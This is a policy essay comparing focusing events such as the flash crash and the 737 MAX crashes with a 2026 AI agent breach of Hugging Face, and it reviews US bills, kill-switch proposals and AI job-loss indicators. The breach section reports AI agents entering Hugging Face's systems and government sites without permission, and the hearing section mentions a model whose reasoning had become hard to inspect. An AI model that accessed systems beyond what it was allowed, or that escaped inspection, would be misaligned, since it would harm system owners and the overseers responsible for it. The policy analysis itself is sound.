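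Containment can also cause problems, as it did on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening and the price bands set off nearly 1,300 halts, which made some funds harder to value. A halt helps only if people can use the pause. In 2010 traders could see that nothing had happened to the companies whose shares had collapsed. If the imaginary benefits agency froze its payments whenever refusals jumped, its staff would have time to look at the claims but would not know how to decide them.

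### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which affected how the nose rose and fell in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. A small vane on each side of the plane measures the angle at which the plane meets the air, but MCAS used the reading from only one of them.

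*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) reports that on the Ethiopian Airlines plane that crashed in March 2019, one angle-of-attack vane showed the nose pointing about 75 degrees up while the other showed a normal climb. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down, and five seconds after the pilots corrected it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This cycle had occurred more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia the previous October. The two crashes killed 346 people.

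The fullest account of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. It describes how another crew survived the same fault on the same Lion Air plane a day before the crash, when a third pilot, riding as a passenger in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the tail control. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know.

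Pilots had not been told that MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later the company asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, whereas federal guidance assumed pilots would take four.

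### How much the FAA had delegated

Two kinds of delegation failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had given software some control over the plane, and the FAA had given Boeing much of the job of checking that software.

American aviation regulators have used private inspectors since the 1920s. Since 2005 the FAA has let whole companies certify products on its behalf, through employees who are supposed to act for the agency. The FAA argues that this frees its own staff for new or risky technology, which is a reasonable aim given that its Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing, has about 40 people. But in September 2016 the agency also delegated the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. Elias reports that a government audit found the FAA first received full details of how MCAS worked in January 2019, after the first crash.

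In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure". The House committee's staff documented four times when such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not all of these broke FAA rules. The staff also concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. This resembles Sahoo's feedback loop between delegation and lost skill.

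### Why it took two crashes

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the design would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the acceptable limit. Without a software fix, they expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency decided that new instructions to pilots would control the risk until July 2019, while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate was an indicator that might have alarmed the public, but it stayed inside the government until a congressional hearing in December 2019.

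The Lion Air crash had other plausible explanations. The European Union had banned the airline from its airspace until 2016. A repair shop in Florida had rebuilt the faulty sensor, and photographs that supposedly showed its installation were of a different plane. Ethiopian Airlines had a better reputation, and its plane had no known faults. The FAA's instructions had been in force for four months when that plane dived in much the same way, so it became much harder to blame one airline's maintenance or one crew.

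Regulators in China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Each could act on its own authority, so people worried about the plane did not depend on one agency admitting that it had been wrong.

### What Congress changed in December 2020

In October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a law required the FAA to "delegate fully" the tasks it had approved a company to perform. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 removed that requirement, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. It also repealed targets for faster certification, which was to be achieved partly through full use of delegation.

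The act gave the FAA the power, from January 2022, to approve or reject each company employee chosen to act on the agency's behalf. It made it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with those employees or for the company to stop them from talking to the FAA's advisers. Manufacturers must tell the FAA how safety-critical systems work and how they can fail, or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety findings. The act also bans discounts tied to pilot training, like the one Boeing promised Southwest.

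Those are structural reforms, but they put conditions on delegation without ending it. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* notes that some people had expected Congress to scrap or radically overhaul the system.

The act also addresses the loss of human skill. Elias cites research showing that pilots of highly automated aircraft become worse at flying by hand. Congress had already told the FAA in 2016 to verify that airline training included chances to practise manual flying. The 2020 act ordered a review of whether pilot standards protect this skill, and told the FAA to press for stronger standards abroad. Aviation has an advantage in detecting skill loss, because an examiner can switch off the autopilot in a simulator and see how well a pilot flies.

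### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

Later events suggest the law has had limited effect. In December 2022 Congress waived the act's requirement for a modern cockpit alerting system for two MAX models still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add other safety features. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against employees acting for the FAA, but that retaliation was still possible.

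By then a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had refitted the plug during assembly without the four bolts that were meant to hold it in place. This was a factory error, so it is not a direct test of a law mainly about aircraft design.

The case does suggest a limit to what taking delegated work back can achieve. The FAA had taken over the final approval of every 737 MAX in 2019, as Funk (2026) recounts in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, so the plane that lost its panel had passed the government's own final check. That check was unlikely to reveal bolts missing behind a cabin wall.

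The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 of the jets a month, a cap it had raised to 47 by the summer of 2026. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue some final approvals in alternating weeks, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 planes again. The FAA (2026) cited eight months of data showing consistent production quality. According to Funk, Boeing and the government's inspectors had similar findings. That might mean that Boeing checks as carefully as the FAA, or that a final check finds little whoever does it. The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors can now look for defects earlier in production, when the missing bolts would still have been noticeable.

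### Why the two reforms differed

The 737 MAX crashes led to deeper reform than the flash crash, and the deaths are the obvious reason. Bereaved relatives testified before Congress, whereas the stock market recovered most of its losses the same afternoon. But the deaths did not make reform faster. The SEC approved the first of its new trading halts five weeks after the flash crash, while Congress took 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash to change aircraft certification.

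It also mattered that one company had designed the plane. Congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and could trace decisions to particular meetings. In the flash crash, many firms' programs had interacted, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full reconstruction. Limiting what firms delegated to these programs would have required rules for a whole industry, which could plausibly say that no single firm was to blame.

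The difference in speed owes more to which policies were already available. Exchanges had used market-wide trading halts since the crash of 1987, so they could adapt them to single shares. In aviation, Congress had most recently chosen to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. Some alternatives existed, including a safety-management rule for manufacturers that the FAA had started work on in 2014, but much of the rest came from investigations after the crashes.

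Birkland's examples suggest that governments usually respond to a disaster by adopting proposals that were already drafted. The 737 MAX is a partial exception, probably because the plane was grounded for 20 months. Boeing and the airlines lost money throughout, so the issue stayed on the agenda while investigators worked out what to change. If the software fix expected in March 2019 had returned the plane to service that spring, Congress might well have left the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing unchanged.

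## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the debate in Washington

AI's clearest focusing event so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without permission. After the flash crash, regulators approved new trading halts within five weeks. By contrast, more than four months after the breach, members of Congress had put forward three major bills about sudden dangers from the most powerful AI models but had passed none of them.

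### Whether the breach fits Birkland's definition

The breach meets each part of Birkland's definition, though it meets some of them only loosely.

| Part of the definition | The breach |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes |
| Rare | Yes in July, less clearly by September |
| Harmful, or a threat of harm | Mainly a threat |
| Concentrated on a definable place or community | Yes, one company |
| Officials and the public learn of it at nearly the same time | Yes, but only because OpenAI disclosed it |

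The harm mattered mostly as a sign of what might come next. An OpenAI spokesman called the breach a warning about increasingly capable AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Legislators can respond to a threat before it does much harm, as Congress did with avian flu when very few people were ill. But nobody had died in the breach, so there were no bereaved relatives to testify like those who did after the 737 MAX crashes.

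Unlike a plane crash, a breach may stay secret unless a company reports it. At a Senate hearing in September, Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, worried that many incidents with AI agents never become public, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

More incidents came to light over the summer. They made the breach look less exceptional but probably strengthened the case for a law, because one company could no longer explain the problem away as its own mistake. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a letter saying that agents breaking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and asking for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A run of incidents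 can be a rough indicator, but without compulsory reporting, nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more common or companies are disclosing more of them.

### From the July bills to the September warnings

On 23 July, within days of the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system might cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

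Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They had published a first draft in June, so the breach drew attention to an existing proposal, as has happened after many disasters.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Several other current and former employees of AI companies also publicly raised concerns. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon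 Musk called for more government oversight.

Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September. That week Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. According to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on 16 September. No vote on any of these bills was expected soon.

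The timing suggests that the warnings did more than the breach to spread concern through Congress. Hawley opened his inquiry more than six weeks after the breach, but two days after Coxon's announcement. The warnings harmed nobody, so they were not a focusing event by Birkland's definition. They worked more like the Surgeon General's report on smoking, with credible people telling officials and the public the same thing on the same day. But without the breach, many legislators might have dismissed the warnings as speculation.

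### Opposition from Trump and Johnson

President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" on 14 September. The next day the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson argued that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. In the Senate, the Republican whip, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. The House was about to begin a six-week recess lasting until after the midterm elections.

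"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The same article describes how quickly Congress acted when the banks were failing in 2008 and when COVID-19 struck. In both cases the losses were enormous and the president wanted a law. In September 2026, AI had not caused enormous losses, and the president did not want a law. Warner may be right that Congress needs a shock before it acts, but the Hugging Face breach was not enough.

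Trump soon changed his approach, though he still did not ask for a law. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that its text said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

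Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By then, according to a September report in Nextgov, which also published Robles's article, OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

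Trump also tried to change the policy image of the technology. On the day of the accord, he signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The fact sheet's title refers to the "Era of Super Intelligence". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Less than three months before it set this deadline, the administration had been calling the danger a hoax.

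### What the government did without a new law

The administration had begun to influence the release of AI models before the breach. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which proposed a voluntary framework for the government to review the most advanced models, known as frontier models. The order said that it created no compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would have blocked a compulsory system unless a statute allowed it.

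The government could still get much of what it wanted by asking. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in early July. The administration also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the administration was responding to private companies' reports of abilities that older and Chinese models already had.

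By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had described the result as de facto licensing. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

These steps were quick because they needed no vote in Congress, but they are also easy to reverse. A new president could abandon the framework as readily as the Federal Reserve abandoned its climate principles, and a company that refused a request could challenge the government's authority in court. The steps cover only which models companies may release, not what a benefits agency or an employer later hands over to those models.

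### The lawsuit, the hearing and a leaked draft

On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It asked for an order against further unauthorised access, not for money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, though it accepts that the breach was serious. The suit doesn't depend on Congress, but even if it succeeds, it will only stop agents from accessing systems without permission, so it wouldn't address cases like that of the benefits agency, which authorised its software.

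Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day without Altman, who had declined to appear. Hawley proposed that AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, suggested strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Senators disagreed about whether slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

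The hearing came closest to addressing a gradual harm when witnesses discussed whether people can check what AI is doing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, said researchers had found a model whose written reasoning people could no longer fully understand. He recommended preserving the ability to inspect such reasoning. When reasoning becomes harder to read, people lose oversight through small technical steps, much as at the benefits agency, but the witnesses were worried about agents that escape control.

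On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft required outside evaluations but set no standards for the evaluators. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have considered the harm that blocking it might do. The draft would also have overridden several state safety laws. Hashim approves of its provisions on company security and automated AI research, but fears that the bill could close the policy window by preventing stronger legislation.

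The history of cigarette labels somewhat supports Hashim's fear, since a weak 1965 law barred stricter federal advertising rules for four years. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Three bills by 4 December

The Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will control Congress from January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

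| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety rules | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Government standards that models must meet |

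None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the first FRONTIER Act, in July, would have displaced California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Hashim and colleagues consider the new bills much stronger than anything Congress had seen. The breach and the warnings therefore changed what legislators were willing to propose, although no law resulted.

The bills still face large obstacles. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, and Trump can veto a bill. This Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

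### What the bills cover

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows most clearly what Congress was trying to prevent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report serious incidents. An independent organisation would also have to assess the very largest developers continuously. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could restrict it for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one.

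The July version defines a catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does. The harm must occur "in a single incident" involving a weapon, a serious crime or a model that escapes control, so the definition again leaves out harm that builds up over years.

The June draft was broader. It ran to 269 pages and included a title on the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require a single incident. That wording might have covered some losses that add up over time, though the other conditions would probably still have excluded the benefits agency. The July bill has no section on work or public decisions. It also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes.

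However, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left states free to regulate how organisations use AI, so Colorado's right to human review could have survived alongside it. The sponsors treated frontier model safety as a federal matter and left most decisions about delegation to AI to the states.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing delegation. It would let a federal AI testing centre require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The rule might prevent the dependence on AI systems that Kokotajlo expects inside these companies, but it would not apply to the much larger number of organisations that only use AI.

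The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability suits the Hugging Face breach but would do little about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a model to misbehave.

### The window after ChatGPT's release

Interest in AI rules had surged in Washington once before. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, safety was a priority for many governments, and OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight the same year, and in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer.

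Almost none of this lasted at the federal level. Congress did little about the senators' report, and Trump cancelled Biden's order soon after he returned to office. The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht thought the policy window was too small for what people hoped to achieve with it. The record in Washington supports him, since legislators were discussing a popular chatbot rather than trying to keep a specific injury from happening again. Europe and Colorado passed laws in 2024, but Europe's was in preparation before ChatGPT, and both have since delayed the laws' main requirements.

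In 2023 the White House wanted oversight of AI, but the risk of losing control of the technology was mostly hypothetical. In 2026 senators could point to a real breach, but the president opposed binding rules. It is too early to call the 2026 policy window a failure, because it opened less than five months ago and a new Congress is about to take over.

After the breach, Schiff's bill revived an idea from an earlier policy window, that a company should need a license to release a powerful model. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed something similar three years before. According to Blumenthal's office, their proposal covered powerful general-purpose models and also models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The coverage of high-risk uses matters for gradual harms, but it is missing from the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

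### Whether the debate crowded out slow harms

No measure aimed mainly at dependence on AI or at automated public decisions has yet advanced in the 2026 policy window, but it is harder to show that the breach crowded such measures out. Bills on job losses have followed a separate path. The clearest possible example of crowding out is the workforce title in the June draft, which the sponsors left out of their shorter bill. But they introduced that bill within days of the breach's disclosure, so the breach probably wasn't the reason. They may have wanted a bill that could pass.

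There is better evidence of crowding out among campaign groups. On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders with its minimum demands for an AI law, which were binding safety standards, compulsory independent evaluations and no weakening of state laws. The letter, from ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, also listed whistleblower protection and children's safety as subjects that deserved attention, but it didn't mention automated decisions or loss of skill. The signatories included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, consumer groups with much wider interests than frontier models. Groups can pursue other aims elsewhere, but Senate leaders learned from this letter what the coalition would insist on.

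Politicians narrowed their focus in a similar way. On 13 September Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that AI was disrupting the economy and everyday life as well as national security, but the bill he introduced in December is about approving frontier models. That is understandable, because the remedy for a breach is more obvious than the remedy for a slow loss of skill. Meanwhile, the government was handing more of its own work to AI. In August 2025, Nextgov reported that the administration hoped AI could help make up for its staffing losses.

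Still, the link between the two kinds of risk could bring slow harms into these bills. An order to shut down a model is only practical if the people who rely on it can manage without it. The benefits agency could have done so in its second year but not in its tenth, when a minister would have had a strong reason not to give the order because it would have stopped the payments. Legislators who want a usable kill switch therefore have their own reason to require that essential services be able to run for a time without AI.

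## Job losses from AI as a measured problem

Governments are better equipped to notice job losses than any other gradual AI harm, because they already count jobs every month. If an indicator can put such a harm on the policy agenda without a disaster, employment should be the easiest case. The cause is harder to identify, because employers stop hiring for many reasons besides AI, whereas about half the lead in Americans' blood came from a single product. In November 2026, for example, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Neither figure shows how much AI contributed.

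### Payroll records of young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and divides them into five groups.

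Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

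Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. Reduced hiring doesn't produce layoff notices that reporters could cover. Meanwhile, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

### Why studies disagree about the cause

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each type of job, because large-scale automation should shrink the jobs most at risk. Its researchers wrote in an article for Brookings that the labour market as a whole was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) quoted the lab in February as saying that anxiety about AI's effect on today's jobs "remains largely speculative".

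The two results are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs are a small share of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so at most 5.7 of every 100 workers were young people in exposed jobs. Growth of 10% would have raised that number to 6.3, but the number fell to 5.1. Even if AI caused the whole gap, its effect would be about 1.2 jobs in every 100, which is easy to miss in figures for the whole economy.

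It is harder to say whether AI caused the job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records going back to 2018 to compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and they adjusted for other explanations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
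| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate of job losses from AI the most, and economists can read that in two ways. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is also best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect.

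The timing is ambiguous too. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, and much of the reversal came before ChatGPT's release. But a return to normal would have ended in late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

The ADP sample also includes few small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Their evidence that hiring slowed at larger firms is much stronger than their evidence for why it slowed.

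### What AI companies and employers report

AI companies can see what people use their systems for, and Anthropic publishes an index that matches queries to its model Claude with the tasks of different occupations. The index separates automation, where people hand a task over to the model, from augmentation, where they do it with the model's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation of extra automation, with no similar pattern for augmentation. This is some of their best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. However, the index covers only one company's customers, and Claude does the sorting. It also can't show whether an employer hired fewer people as a result.

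Employers' explanations for job cuts are easier to understand but less reliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts by the reason companies give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Yet announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

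A company with weak sales may prefer to blame AI for job cuts because that sounds like modernisation. Others may avoid mentioning AI. Amazon attributed large cuts to reducing bureaucracy while it was investing heavily in AI. Some announcements also concern cuts planned years ahead, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. Counts of job cuts also leave out people whom firms never hired, and reduced hiring caused most of the gap in the payroll data.

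### Attempts to build official indicators

Since March 2025, New York has required companies filing the state's notice of a large layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. If automation had contributed to layoffs at only 5% of those companies, about eight should have ticked it.

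AI may rarely cause large layoffs in New York. But companies also have reasons to be more careful on a government form than in a statement to investors. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said the state needed to explain what counts and whether companies have to answer.

| Measure | What it would record | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Whether automation contributed | In use, with no layoffs attributed to AI in the first year |
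| New York's AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, reported yearly by firms with more than 50 employees | Passed in June; awaiting the governor's decision in early September |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October |
| California's SB 951 | Mass layoffs caused by AI, with a public summary every quarter | Signed on 30 September; starts in July 2027 |
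| Warner–Hawley bill in Congress | AI-related layoffs at major companies and federal agencies | Not passed; a House version followed in June |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act in Congress | AI use at work, through new questions in federal surveys | Still a bill when a Senate panel discussed it in July |

The New York bill would cover effects on hiring that layoff notices miss, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). On 4 September, its supporters were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). California's law depends on employers' honesty, much as New York's tick box does, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves existing penalties unchanged.

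The Warner–Hawley bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), went to committee in November 2025. It would have the Labor Department publish what companies report, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Like the frontier AI bills, it will lapse when this Congress ends.

Better statistics might reveal more about AI's effect on jobs than employers' explanations can. At the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, although the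 two groups probably differed before any firm adopted AI. For now, the closest thing to a regular indicator is a monthly dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) produces with ADP. It depends on ADP, a private company, continuing to share its records.

### Polls and the 2026 midterms

Job loss is one of several effects of AI that worry Americans. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, 77% that someone might use it to cause political chaos, and 61% about its energy use. The poll asked about each concern separately, so it doesn't show which one people would vote on.

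The midterm results are hard to interpret for the same reason. NBC's exit polls found that voters cared most about the economy and strongly preferred Democrats on it (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Fear of AI may have contributed, but unemployment was only 4.1% in October and inflation was 3.8%, so prices are a likelier explanation.

The clearest exit poll result on AI was about data centres, not jobs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building them in their own communities. Neighbours of a data centre can organise more easily than the young people whom firms didn't hire, who are scattered across the country.

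### Leicht's argument that the headline may come too late

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht says he thinks many people in AI policy are waiting for a shock that may never come. He expects each year's graduates to find slightly fewer jobs at consulting and software firms, and each new company to hire slightly fewer people. No single month would be bad enough to make headlines. By the time enough people had lost out to become a political force, it would be too late for a law to prevent those losses.

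The payroll data suggest he is right about official monthly figures. If all of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States followed the pattern in the ADP sample, which probably overstates the loss, a gap of 1.2 jobs in every 100 would mean about 1.9 million missing jobs, or about 45,000 a month over 43 months. The government's estimate of monthly job growth has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so nobody could find a loss of that size in any one month's report.

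He is less convincing about headlines. The payroll study made news in August 2025 because it reported the total of years of small changes, as the Institute of Medicine did with deaths from medical error. The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI can also jump suddenly. It reached 20,992 in November 2026, more than 16 times October's figure, and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN put that jump in the headline of its report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Legislators have noticed too. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills about AI's effects on work that members of Congress introduced in the year to March 2026.

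So job losses have reached the policy agenda without a disaster, at least in the sense that officials are discussing them. But the laws in the table are mostly about gathering information, and none of them limits how many jobs an employer may automate. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Tying help to an indicator would avoid the delay of a new vote in a crisis. But a slow decline of the kind Leicht describes might never trigger the extension, and graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would instead make the companies that gain most from AI pay towards a fund for workers, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big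 Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

Leicht also predicts that unions and employers will lead the debate on jobs and push aside the groups that now work on AI safety. California fits this prediction so far, since the state's union federation sponsored SB 951. Workers therefore have an organised ally that people claiming benefits lack. However, unions have more reason to protect jobs than to check whether their members can still work without AI.

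### What employment figures leave out

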